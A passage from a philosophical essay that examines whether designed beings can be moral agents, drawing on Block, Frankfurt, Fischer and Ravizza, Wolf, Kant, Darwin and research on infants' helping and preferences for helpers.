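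Block considers a much larger figure of 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, assuming 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences per conversation. This is more than the number of particles in the universe, but he replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to show, as he intends, that sensible behaviour does not by itself amount to intelligence, and also that varied and suitable responses do not by themselves make a moral agent.

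The numbers still matter for judging actual beings, because a being that holds long, sensible conversations about whatever comes up can't be taking every reply from a complete table. It must work out at least some of them. So although variety alone proves little, varied behaviour that keeps fitting new circumstances is good evidence that nobody wrote down each response beforehand.

Block also argues that a designed machine can have intelligence of its own. If engineers gave a machine general abilities to learn and solve problems, he says, the intelligence would be the machine's, just as a person's intelligence is her own even if her parents worked hard to produce it. The fault in the conversation machine is that someone thought of each reply in advance. This counts against the essayist, who treats being designed as though it meant having ready-made responses.

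*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his diagnosis and argues that the machine is unintelligent because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not the process inside it. If that is right, the machine's behaviour must differ in some important way from an intelligent person's. But the difference can't be the number of responses it has, because it has more than anyone could ever use.

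### Three devices and a hundred situations

Counting a device's responses leaves out how it arrives at them. For example, three devices that help an elderly man at home might each face the same 100 situations. The first has a table with 100 different responses, one for each situation. The second picks one of those 100 responses at random each time, with equal chances. The third starts with a few responses and revises what it does based on the results.

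The table gives 100 different responses. The randomiser gives about 63 on average, because it repeats some responses and each one has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of never coming up in 100 draws. The learner might end up with only 20, because many of the situations call for the same response. If a moral agent needed as many different responses as possible, the table would be the best candidate and the learner the worst.

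Suppose that in one of the situations the man asks for the balcony door to be opened, and opening it is normally the right response. This time his granddaughter is leaning against the door. The table has no entry for this, so the first device opens the door and the girl falls. The randomiser has a 1% chance of opening the door, whether or not she is there. She will probably be safe, but only because the randomiser will probably do something irrelevant, such as watering the plants.

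The learner does better if earlier experience has taught it that people fall when something they are leaning on moves. If it hasn't learned that yet, it may hurt the girl first and revise its behaviour afterwards. It may also learn the wrong lesson. If it judges outcomes only by how soon the door opens, it will get better at ignoring anyone in the way. The value of being able to revise depends on what the learner can notice and what it counts as a mistake.

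Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, draw similar distinctions. Systems in their first class turn inputs into outputs without memory. Systems in the second class have internal states that carry information from the past, but their rules stay the same. In the third class, the system's own activity changes its rules. They propose that only systems in the third class can be agents, though belonging to it is not enough to make a system an agent.

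On this proposal, the table and the randomiser are not agents of any kind, while the learner might be. That seems reasonable for these three, but as a general rule it risks confusing how an agent got its abilities with whether it has them. If the learner stopped revising its rules after it had learned about doors and people, it would no longer belong to the third class, yet it would still keep the door shut when it saw the girl. This question about adaptability matters a good deal for machines. For the man and his granddaughter, what matters is whether a device would treat the girl's position as a reason to leave the door alone.

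### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Mark Ravizza give a more precise account of this ability in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), where they say that responsibility requires what they call guidance control. Roughly, an agent has guidance control of an action when it comes from the agent's own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a response to hypnosis. On their separate, historical account of ownership, a mechanism is the agent's own only if she has taken responsibility for it.

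To check whether a mechanism is responsive to reasons, they hold it fixed and ask what would happen if there were a sufficient reason to act differently. A strongly responsive mechanism would lead the agent to recognise the reason and act on it. Responsibility can't require this much. A man may stay in the pub while knowing that he ought to go home to his sick daughter, and he is to blame because he knows it.

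A mechanism is weakly responsive if there is even one possible case in which the agent would act differently for a sufficient reason. This test is too weak. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who passes it although he intuitively isn't responsible, and reports that Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns". Suppose, for example, that a thief would put a coat back if it cost exactly a thousand pounds, but not if it cost more or if its owner would freeze without it. One reason would stop him, but he plainly has no general grasp of the reasons for leaving other people's coats alone.

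Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to separate recognising reasons, which they call receptivity, from acting on them, which they call reactivity. *Revising Reasons Reactivity (2014)* explains that a moderately responsive mechanism is regularly receptive but only weakly reactive. The agent has to recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and for moral responsibility some of those reasons must be moral ones. She has to be able to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise, but she doesn't have to do so reliably. The man in the pub meets these conditions, but the thief doesn't because he isn't receptive enough.

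Weak reactivity may still be too weak a requirement for responsibility. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* reports that the philosopher Alfred Mele objects to this part of the theory. A man might have such severe agoraphobia that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. There is a reason on which he would act, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing his sister's funeral, even though he understands exactly why he should go. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires much more control than Fischer and Ravizza's view does. The agoraphobic man's case gives that some support, although it is hard to raise the standard enough to excuse him without also excusing the man in the pub.

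Though disputed, the account distinguishes the three devices better than counting their responses does. The randomiser fails outright because the girl's position does not affect the chance that it will open the door. The table fails when it meets a reason its author did not foresee. The learner passes if it can recognise the danger to the girl and leave the door shut because of it. This would not make it morally responsible, since it might not understand why hurting her is wrong, but it would have an ability that the other two lack.

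Block's conversation machine is a harder case. If its list is complete, it contains a suitable reply to every reason anyone could offer. It will agree to keep a secret if told that a friend's life depends on it, and refuse if told that keeping the secret would kill the friend. It is as responsive to reasons as a very wise person, judging only by what it would say under different conditions.

Fischer and Ravizza can answer that receptivity means recognising a reason, and the machine recognises none. It only matches one string of letters with another, and the programmers recognised the reasons when they wrote the list. This seems right, but it means that no record of behaviour, however long, can completely settle whether an agent is receptive to reasons. We also need to know something about how the behaviour comes about. The problem is less serious in practice, because no table could be complete,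 and an incomplete one will sooner or later face a case it doesn't cover, such as a girl leaning on a door.

### Learning without living through it

Premise 3 says that the agent must have lived through the varied responses before choosing among them. The top floor of Dennett's tower counts against this. The Gregorian creature is there, above the Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. Dennett named it after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who stressed that people who use a well-made tool gain some of its designer's intelligence. With scissors, a child can cut a neat curve without having to discover how two blades work together. Dennett thinks words are the most important tools of this kind.

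The four kinds of creature avoid poisonous mushrooms in different ways. Darwinian creatures may evolve a dislike for the taste of a poisonous mushroom after many that lacked the dislike have died. A Skinnerian creature may eat one, fall ill and avoid them afterwards. A Popperian creature may remember that a similar mushroom made it ill and imagine what would happen if it ate this one. A woman with a field guide is a Gregorian creature and doesn't need any of these methods, because the guide records what others learned from being poisoned.

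Much moral learning is like learning from the field guide. A new doctor learns from teachers and rules not to discuss patients with their neighbours, and from stories about careless remarks that destroyed people's marriages or lost them their jobs. Like the woman who has never betrayed a friend, she can learn that something is wrong without doing it first.

The essayist could reply that imagining a response is a way of experiencing it. That would make premise 3 much easier to accept, but also much easier for a designed being to satisfy. An android that worked out the likely results of several plans before choosing one would have "experienced" them all in this sense. The second stage of Brembs's two-stage model is similar, because it can discard an option before the option affects behaviour.

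A better reply is the weaker claim that foresight requires some lived experience. Perhaps the doctor understands the stories only because she has felt embarrassed or let down herself. But that claim is no objection to a being that learned the rest from other people, since all of us learned most of what we understand that way.

### Whether the agent could have done otherwise

"Capable of varied responses" can also mean having more than one option at the moment of choice. Some philosophers think the options have to be good ones. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. His choices are so meagre that he is not really directing his own life.

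That is a good point about autonomy, but moral choice requires far fewer options. If a second thirsty man were in the pit, the first could give him the drop of water or keep it, and those two options would be enough for a serious moral decision. It is harder to say whether a moral agent needs even two options.

Most philosophers long assumed that a person is morally responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this principle in a 1969 article, *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. In one version of his example, a man named Jones is deciding whether to poison a rival, and another man, Black, wants him to do it. Black would rather not interfere, so he plants a device in Jones's brain that will make Jones decide to go ahead, but only if he is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to poison the rival, and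 the device does nothing.

Jones could not have decided otherwise, because the device would have stopped him. But he seems just as guilty as he would have been if Black had never existed, since the device played no part in what he did. If so, a person can be responsible without having had an alternative.

Robert Kane and David Widerker developed the main reply, which concerns how the device can detect what Jones is about to decide. It needs some earlier sign, such as a blush. If the sign guarantees what he will decide, earlier causes have already settled his decision. People who think that nobody is responsible for a decision settled in this way will not agree that Jones is responsible, so using the example against them assumes what it was meant to prove. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided either way after it appeared, so he had an alternative.

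This is a strong reply to the original example, but Frankfurt's defenders have since devised examples that don't rely on a sign. In a case by Mele and David Robb, Black starts a process that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes it himself at that moment. Philosophers still disagree about whether the case makes sense. So Frankfurt has made the principle much harder to take for granted, though he has not forced everyone to give it up.

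His example also separates two abilities that premise 2 treats as one. Jones can respond differently to different reasons. If he had learned that the rival had a young child, his own deliberation might have favored sparing the man, although Black's device would then have overruled it. But he lacks a second option in the actual circumstances. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* explains that Fischer and Ravizza require only the first ability. On their view, the process that actually produced the action must be suitably responsive to reasons, whether or not the agent could have done anything else.

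Unlike Jones, a fruit fly in the white drum can turn left or right in the same circumstances, at least as far as anyone can tell from outside its brain, but no moral reason would affect which way it turns. Jones is a murderer even though he could not do otherwise. The ability to respond to moral reasons therefore seems to matter more to moral agency than the ability to do otherwise.

### Being unable to do wrong

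The philosopher Susan Wolf argues that the need for alternatives depends on whether the agent acts well or badly. She set out this view in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) and developed it in *Freedom within Reason* (1990). In one of her examples, two people on separate beaches each see a child struggling in the water and swim out to save him. One could have stayed on the beach, but the other could not, because she sees so clearly why the child needs her help. Wolf thinks the second rescuer deserves just as much praise as the first.

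Wolf thinks blame is different. Suppose a man grew up among people so brutal that he cannot see why cruelty is wrong. If he really cannot act well, blaming him for acting badly seems unfair. In her view, responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which he lacks. The second rescuer has that ability and uses it, so it doesn't matter that she cannot do the opposite.

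Jones's case is a problem for the second half of this view. Black's device ensured that Jones couldn't do the right thing, yet he still seems blameworthy. Wolf's defenders could say that he had the ability and lacked only the opportunity, just as a pianist keeps the ability to play when someone locks the piano. He was able to see what was wrong with poisoning people and to be moved by it. The man raised among brutes is more like someone who never learned to play. On this reading, Wolf's asymmetry concerns the agent's grasp of moral reasons and has little to do with how many options the agent has.

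If Wolf is right, a designer who made a being incapable of cruelty would not necessarily have prevented it from being a moral agent. It would depend on how the designer did it. Imagine two robots that never hit anyone, one because a safety catch locks its arm whenever it is about to, and the other because it understands what hitting people would do to them and cannot bring itself to do it. The robot that understands would be much more like the second rescuer.

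Immanuel Kant described the limiting case in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A "holy will", such as God's, necessarily wills what is good. Kant says that no commands apply to it and that "ought" is out of place, because nothing in it could incline it to do otherwise. Human beings experience morality as duties because we are often tempted to do something else. For Kant, the holy will is nonetheless perfectly rational and perfectly good, and he would have found it absurd to say that God was missing something because He could not be tempted to do wrong.

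Whether a holy will counts as a moral agent depends partly on the definition. It acts for moral reasons, but it has no duties in Kant's sense of constraints, so it would not fit Haksar's description of moral agents as beings with duties who are open to blame. This gives little support to the view that a moral agent must have real alternatives. If a being lacked only temptation, refusing to call it a moral agent would be a decision about how to use the term, not a criticism of the being.

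But Kant would not have accepted that always behaving well is enough for moral agency. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he mocks the idea that people are free merely because the causes of their actions are inside them. He says that this would be the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once it has been wound up. A holy will is as reliable as a turnspit, but it does what is good because it is good, whereas a turnspit would keep turning even if this did harm.

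## Choosing what serves welfare and acting for moral reasons

Premise 4 of the essayist's argument is that moral choice consists in choosing the responses that best serve welfare, but the essayist never specifies whose welfare. The essay moves from self-preservation to cooperation and then to laws that allow people "a more pleasant way of life", as though these were a single goal that people gradually got better at reaching.

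Serving one's own welfare, another person's and a group's are different goals, and they can conflict. A man who runs from a tiger and leaves his brother behind serves his own welfare. If he goes back with a spear, he helps his brother at some risk to himself. If the whole village drives the tiger into the next valley, the villagers benefit but the people there are worse off. Natural selection doesn't reliably promote any of these kinds of welfare, because it favours whatever leaves more descendants, and an anxious, miserable animal may leave many. The essayist therefore needs to explain how creatures that looked after themselves came to care about anyone else.

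### Darwin's account of conscience

Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. He described four stages. In the first, social instincts lead animals to enjoy each other's company, feel some sympathy for each other and help each other, though only within their group. The second comes with better memory. Hunger is strong while it lasts but hard to recall vividly afterwards, whereas the social instincts are always present, so a man who stole food because he was hungry is bothered by the memory of the theft once the hunger has gone. In the third, language allows the community to tell its members how it wants them to act, and sympathy makes them care what others think. In the fourth, habit strengthens all of this until good conduct takes little effort.

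Darwin illustrates the second stage with swallows, which sometimes migrate in late autumn and leave their young to die in the nest. He thought that a swallow who couldn't stop picturing her chicks would feel agonies of remorse once she reached the south.

This gives the essayist an explanation, missing from the essay, of how living through one's responses can lead to moral choice. Darwin's thief acts, regrets it and resolves to act differently. But at the third stage, a child can learn from her parents that theft is shameful without first stealing and regretting it. Darwin also holds that a being is moral if it has the present ability to weigh what it has done, and why, against what it might do next, and to judge both.

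Darwin's account explains why conscience can oppose a person's strongest desire, but not why conscience ought to win. He repeats a magistrate's report about an Aboriginal man in Western Australia whose wife had died of a disease. The man believed he owed it to her to kill a woman from a distant tribe. When the magistrate forbade it, the man grew thin and couldn't rest. He later disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health, and his other wife said he had killed someone. Colonial reports like this are unreliable, but even if the story is false, it illustrates how a person can feel a deep and lasting duty to commit murder.

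Darwin knew that people could have had a very different conscience. If they grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026), in *Social interdependencies*, proposed that the first "ought-thoughts" arose in animals caring for their young, and that animals that formed stable societies then extended them to mates and other close companions. Darwin also suspected that social feelings grew out of parental affection. If so, concern for others' welfare began with offspring, and its extension to strangers needs a further explanation.

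### How helping others could pay

Helping people other than one's relatives raises a well-known problem. Suppose that each of ten people can give up one unit of food to produce three units, which all ten then share equally. If everyone does this, each person gains two units. If one person shirks, he gains 2.7 units, while each of the others gains only 1.7. A group of helpers does better than a group of shirkers, who gain nothing, but a shirker among helpers does best within the group and is likely to leave the most children.

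The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala (2010) explains in *The Difference of Being Human* that evolutionists generally doubt that competition between groups can keep altruism stable in animals. He thinks humans are different because they can understand the benefits of altruism and protect it with laws.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues propose another solution, the interdependence hypothesis. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* explains that individuals in very social species depend on particular partners, and that early humans came to depend on foraging together in a process that probably began around two million years ago. If a man can't hunt without his partner, he benefits from keeping the partner alive. Suppose he gives up one unit to help, the partner gains five, and each unit the partner gains is worth 0.3 units to him on later hunts.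 He gets back 1.5 units, more than he gave up. Biologists use the same kind of calculation to explain why animals help their relatives.

*Precís of a natural history of human morality* (Tomasello, 2018) describes morality as a special form of cooperation that developed between individual partners and within cultural groups. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* summarises Tomasello's scheme as containing three kinds of motive. Sympathy leads people to put someone else's interests before their own. Mutual respect leads them to treat others fairly, as equals who deserve a share. Commitment leads them to put a joint project before their private wishes, and to feel guilty when they don't.

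This improves on the essayist's account because it explains why people might care about fairness and commitments as well as about avoiding fights. But it works best for people who depend on each other, and it doesn't explain as easily why a traveller should care about a beggar in a city he will never visit again. Darwin appealed to reason to explain such concern. He wrote that once tribes had united into nations, "the simplest reason" would show people that they should extend their sympathy to fellow citizens they had never met, and then only an artificial barrier would stop them from extending it to everyone. But reason leads there only if one already thinks that being a foreigner makes no moral difference. A nationalist who denies this may be wrong, but he isn't necessarily making a logical mistake.

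Evolutionary history can't settle the argument between them. *Questioning origins* points out that anyone who bases morality on emotions has to decide which emotions count as moral, and argues that this decision involves ethical assumptions. Hostility to outsiders, for example, may have evolved alongside sympathy, so anyone who calls only sympathy moral is applying a standard that didn't come from the evolutionary history of the two emotions.

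### Ayala's three abilities

Ayala separates two senses of the question of whether morality is biological. He thinks the capacity to judge actions right or wrong is part of human nature, but that the particular norms people judge by are mostly products of culture. In the same way, human biology explains why people can speak but not why some of them speak Chinese.

He thinks the capacity for ethics requires three abilities: foreseeing the consequences of one's actions, judging some outcomes better than others, and choosing between courses of action. Pulling a trigger isn't a moral action if the person doesn't know it will fire a bullet, has no preference between her enemy's life and his death, or can't help pulling it.

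Ayala argues that all three abilities come from high intelligence, which natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors make and use tools. He calls the moral sense an exaptation, a trait that evolved for one purpose and later came to serve another. Feathers, for instance, seem to have evolved for warmth before birds used them to fly. Supporters of a rival theory, gene–culture coevolution, think that moral emotions and moral norms evolved together and that natural selection favoured them directly. Ayala replies that this would have made moral codes more alike than they are.

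Whichever theory is right, the three abilities are not enough to explain moral choice. A con man who befriends a widow foresees that she will lose her savings, prefers that outcome and chooses it over leaving her alone. He has all three abilities, which helps explain why we can blame him, but we can't tell from them what he would need to treat her well. Ayala defines moral behaviour as taking the effects on others into account "in a sympathetic way", yet sympathy is not on his list. He suggests that empathy comes from intelligence, which allows us to understand what harms other people. But the con man has that understanding and uses it to make his living.

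### Doing the right thing for the right reasons

Premise 4 might describe either what makes a choice right or what the person making it cares about. Darwin draws this distinction when he calls the greatest happiness principle the standard of conduct and not its motive. A man who runs into a burning house to save someone may do what the general happiness requires without thinking about it.

If the premise is only about the standard, it also covers choices that aren't made for moral reasons. In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because it is good for business. Kant says that the shopkeeper's honesty accords with duty but has no moral worth, which means roughly that he deserves no moral credit for it. His customers are as well off as they would be with a more principled shopkeeper.

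The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whose view Nailer adopts, holds that people deserve praise when they do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A woman who gives to charity only for the tax deduction doesn't deserve praise. She wouldn't deserve it even if the pursuit of profit reliably made everyone better off, so the unreliability of her motive isn't the problem. Believing that she was acting rightly wouldn't be enough either. If she gave because she thought cutting her tax bill was her moral duty, she would be confused, and her giving wouldn't make her admirable.

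Arpaly's best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim. Later he writes a letter to Jim's owner, but he remembers how Jim used to stand Huck's watch to let him sleep, and he tears the letter up even though he expects to go to hell for it.

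Arpaly thinks Huck deserves a good deal of moral credit for helping Jim, even though he believes he is doing wrong. So on her view, moral credit does not require acting on one's belief about what is right. On her reading, Huck's time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. He helps Jim because Jim is a person, which is also the reason helping him is right.

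This depends on what Huck is responding to. If he only wanted to keep Jim's company on the raft, he would be closer to the shopkeeper. Not long after he tears up the letter, he makes up a story about a steamboat accident and says that it hurt nobody, though it killed a black man. He is playing a part, so the remark may not show what he thinks. Still, he may have learned to see Jim as a person without yet seeing other black people that way. In that case his grasp of the moral reason would be narrow, but he would still be acting on it when he protects Jim.

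Huck's story also gives the developmental claim some support, because he learned to see Jim as he does by living alongside him. But he deserves credit for what moves him to tear up the letter. He would have deserved as much credit if he had seen Jim that way on their first night together and protected him then.

### Three people help a child

A girl falls off her scooter and cuts her knee. Suppose one of three people is nearby. Each would pick her up, clean the cut and find her father. Ben would do it because people have thanked and rewarded him for helping before. Ruth would be following a rule that one should always help a child who has fallen. Omar would see that the girl was hurt and want her to feel better.

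Nobody watching could tell them apart, but they would behave differently if the circumstances changed. If people stopped rewarding Ben, he might keep helping for a while and then lose the habit. If the girl said she wanted to get up by herself, Ruth's rule would still require her to help, whereas Omar would probably let the girl try. If a boy sat pale and silent on a bench after a wasp sting, Ruth's rule wouldn't apply because he hadn't fallen.

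Concern has its own weaknesses. Omar may rush to the child who is screaming and overlook a quiet one with a head injury, so a rule about checking the quiet ones first would help him. In an example from the philosopher Barbara Herman, someone sees a person struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night. Sympathy alone would lead him to help, but to act well he also has to consider whether the person is a thief.

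Ruth may be acting for a moral reason too. If she follows her rule because she thinks whoever is nearest owes a hurt child help, she is responding to something that makes helping right. But if she works at the park and follows the rule only to keep her job, she is acting out of self-interest, like the shopkeeper.

Someone whose concern for others was shaped by rewards can also act for moral reasons. Suppose that Omar's parents beamed at him whenever he comforted his little sister, and that he would never have become so kind if they hadn't. Rewards would then explain his concern, just as they explain Ben's habit, but he wouldn't be helping the girl to get a reward.

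The same is true of natural selection. The Darwin Correspondence Project quotes a notebook in which Darwin described sympathy so active that "the individual forgets itself" and helps others at its own expense. In *The Descent of Man*, he tells of a small monkey at the zoo that was terrified of a baboon but attacked it to save a keeper who was its friend. Darwin thought sympathy had spread because communities with more sympathetic members raised more offspring, but the monkey wasn't trying to increase anyone's offspring. He didn't call its action moral because he doubted that monkeys could look back on their conduct and judge it, a doubt that doesn't depend on whether sympathy had helped communities raise more offspring.

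A response may exist because it was useful, and a person may still make it because it is right. So we can't conclude that a choice is moral because it has the evolutionary history the essayist describes, or that it isn't moral because it lacks that history.

### Promises, fairness and desert

Welfare may be the wrong standard even if everyone's welfare counts. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other consequences equally good. If only welfare mattered, one ought to break the promise for one extra unit. Ross thought this was plainly wrong, and most people would probably agree.

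Fairness causes similar trouble. Suppose three sisters look after their mother. If they divide the work equally, each has a welfare of 10, for a total of 30. If the youngest does all of it, her sisters have 14 each and she has 3, for a total of 31. The second arrangement produces more welfare, but the youngest would have a good reason to complain. Desert is also a problem, because a sheriff who frames an innocent man may prevent a riot in which several people would have died, but the man hasn't done anything to deserve prison.

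Utilitarians, who hold that welfare is what matters in the end, can reasonably reply that welfare itself favours a firm habit of keeping promises, because nobody could rely on people who kept them only when doing so produced the most welfare. The same argument supports habits of sharing fairly and holding honest trials. It explains why these habits are useful, but it is less convincing as an account of what the promise-keeper has in mind, which is usually that he gave someone his word.

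Premise 4 can be neutral in this dispute. Ayala says that his three conditions don't commit him to judging actions only by their benefits, and Nailer allows moral motives to concern welfare, autonomy or fairness. A doctor who asks for a patient's consent because the decision is the patient's to make acts for a moral reason, even if the treatment would help the patient with or without consent. We can therefore reword the premise to say that moral choice is choosing for moral reasons. A utilitarian who thinks all moral reasons are ultimately about welfare can accept this, and so can Ross, who disagrees about what the reasons are. The new wording also excludes the shopkeeper's choice, which counted as moral under the original.

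The change makes premise 3 harder to defend, though. If morality is only about welfare, it makes some sense to say that an agent has to live through its responses first, because experience teaches people what hurts. It is less obvious what experience would teach them about promises. Suppose a woman promises a dying friend that she will burn his diaries without reading them. If she reads them first, nobody will ever know, and nothing bad need come of it. Reading them wouldn't show her what was wrong with doing so, so she would have to realise some other way that she owed it to him not to look.

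### The standard a learner starts with

Trial and error has a similar limit even when the results are easy to see. A learner keeps some responses and drops others only because it already counts some outcomes as better. A baby who finds that crying brings milk will cry the next time she is hungry, because she already counts milk as better than hunger. She didn't learn that by trial and error, which would have required her to already count some other outcome as good. An older child may learn to value coins because they buy sweets, but babies like sweet tastes from birth.

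These first likings are pre-set, like a newborn's other inherited responses. A person who develops by trying out responses and keeping the better ones always starts with something pre-set. The essayist can't disqualify replicants merely for having a pre-set starting point, since humans have one too.

Darwin and John Stuart Mill disagreed about how much of morality is inborn. Mill believed people acquire their moral feelings. *Darwin against Utilitarians* (2009) reproduces a footnote in which Darwin replied that social feelings are instinctive in other animals and asked why they should not be so in humans. He thought it "extremely improbable" that each individual acquires the moral sense during his lifetime. But even if Mill was right, a child must already care about something before she can acquire moral feelings. If she learns to feel guilty about lying because her parents' disapproval upsets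 her, she must already care about their disapproval or about something connected with it.

A follower of Kant might object that reason can supply a standard without inborn likings. Perhaps a rational being can work out that it shouldn't make an exception of itself. Its first moral standard then wouldn't be pre-set, but it wouldn't have come from living through varied responses either, so the objection doesn't support premise 3.

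The essayist's best reply is that people can revise the standards they start with. Darwin thought that social impulses gave early humans only "a rude rule of right and wrong", which improved as people learned to foresee more distant consequences and rejected harmful customs. Individuals can change in a similar way. A boy who enjoys teasing a friend learns that the friend has been crying about it, and he stops finding it funny. On this view, it doesn't matter that his first likings were pre-set, because he can change them.

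This reply is right that the boy relies on one standard, his concern for his friend, to correct another, and that he would have to rely on something else to correct that concern. But this doesn't mean that any particular standard is permanent. He could replace every one of his standards over time, as long as he didn't replace them all at once.

But revising one's standards doesn't always improve them. A kind young man may join a firm of ruthless traders and gradually persuade himself that pity is a weakness. He has revised his standards more thoroughly than most people do, and he is worse for it. Revision helps only when the person is responding to good reasons. People can also act well without revising their standards. Huck helps Jim without ever giving up the principle that doing so is theft. Wolf's second rescuer, who cannot leave a child to drown, is no less a moral agent if she also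 cannot stop caring whether children drown.

A more modest version of the reply would require only that a moral agent be able to notice and correct its moral mistakes. This requirement is reasonable and would exclude a being whose responses were all permanently fixed. But it concerns what the agent can do now. A being that had this ability from its first day would meet the requirement before making any mistakes, unless the ability can only be gained by making them.

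## Evidence from children and from people who developed differently

Whether people can learn to correct moral mistakes without first making them is partly an empirical question. If premise 3 is true of human beings, we would expect children to try out a range of kind and unkind responses before they make moral choices. We would also expect people who can't learn from their responses in the usual way to make bad moral choices. Researchers have tested both predictions, though often on very small groups.

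### Babies and helpers

Six-month-olds have had almost no opportunity to help or hinder anyone, so if they already favoured those who help, some kind of moral evaluation would come before any trying out of different responses. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported this preference in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape pushed the climber up from below, and in others a third shape pushed it back down. When an experimenter then offered the babies the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

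Goldman, a science journalist, quotes the researchers' argument that this reaction includes a crucial component of genuine moral judgement. The babies had never interacted with any of the characters, so they reacted as bystanders with nothing at stake.

Damian Scarf and colleagues (2012) suggested a simpler explanation, that the babies just liked seeing the climber bounce up and down when it reached the top. Hamlin replied in *An Eye on Animacy and Intention* that the babies' responses depend on whether the climber keeps looking towards the top of the hill, which makes its goal clear.

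Researchers have had trouble repeating these results. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) twice tried and failed to reproduce a related study in which 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that had helped another open a box. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), who had detailed advice from Hamlin, showed animations of the hill scenes to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, and exactly half reached for the helper.

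The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers. For *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories ran the hill experiment and got usable results from 567 babies aged about 5.5 to 10.5 months. About 49% of those who saw a climber chose the helper, which is what chance would produce.

The question may still be open. In 2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported that 11-month-olds looked more at a helper than at a hinderer in a scene involving a ball. The effect may be larger in that scene than in the hill scene, and looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of ManyBabies' first decade, warns that larger samples alone can't fix some limitations of current methods.

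For now, though, the 2007 result is too doubtful to be strong evidence against premise 3. Its failure to replicate doesn't support the premise either, since it isn't evidence about how older children come to tell right from wrong. Even a reliable preference for helpers might not be moral. A baby might reach for a helper because she expects something good from it, just as a dog goes to whoever usually has food. Dahl (2014), in *Definitions and Developmental Processes in Research on Infant Morality*, urges caution about crediting infants with evaluations and judgements at all.

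### Toddlers who help

The evidence for early helping is stronger. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested whether 24 infants aged 18 months would help a man they had just met. In each of ten tasks he ran into a problem, such as dropping a marker he couldn't reach or bumping into a closed cabinet with his hands full of magazines. Each task also had a control version in which he didn't need help, such as throwing the marker down on purpose. Each infant saw five tasks in which the man needed help and five control versions.

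In six of the ten tasks, the infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem than in the control versions. The comparison rules out the explanation that they simply liked picking up markers or opening cabinets. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. They got no reward or praise, and they usually acted within about five seconds, before the man had looked at them or said anything.

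Warneken and Tomasello also tested three young human-raised chimpanzees. All three fetched objects that their caretaker was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem. The researchers suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal easy to see. If so, the chimpanzees may have been willing to help with the other problems but unable to tell what help was needed.

An 18-month-old has had plenty of time to learn from experience. Many toddlers spend months handing things back and forth with their parents, who smile and thank them. Warneken and Tomasello reply that infants this young can't have had much verbal encouragement, and that many of the tasks would have been new to them.

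*Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, a later paper by the same two psychologists, gives their reply some support. In its experiment, infants who had received a material reward for helping were less likely to help afterwards than infants who had received praise or nothing. A habit learned for a reward might also fade once the reward stopped, but that wouldn't explain why the infants who never received one went on helping more.

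Toddlers don't seem to need to leave people in difficulty and see that this works out worse before they start helping. It is less clear that their helping is a moral choice. They want the person to get what he is after, and they would presumably help him even if he were trying to steal something.

### Hitting first and stopping later

The closest thing to direct evidence for premise 3 comes from research on toddlers' use of force. A common explanation is that infants hit people because they get frustrated and can't control it. The psychologist Audun Dahl investigated whether they also hit people without provocation. He studied infants aged 11 to 24 months, using their mothers' reports in one study and observing their everyday lives in another.

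In both studies, more than half of the acts of force were unprovoked and came without any sign of distress. Dahl suggests that an infant may hit someone to find out what happens, or pat someone much too hard. These unprovoked acts became less common late in the second year, but provoked acts did not show the same decline. Jarrett (2015), in *Most acts of aggression by toddlers are unprovoked*, adds that parents and siblings were especially likely to react negatively to the unprovoked acts.

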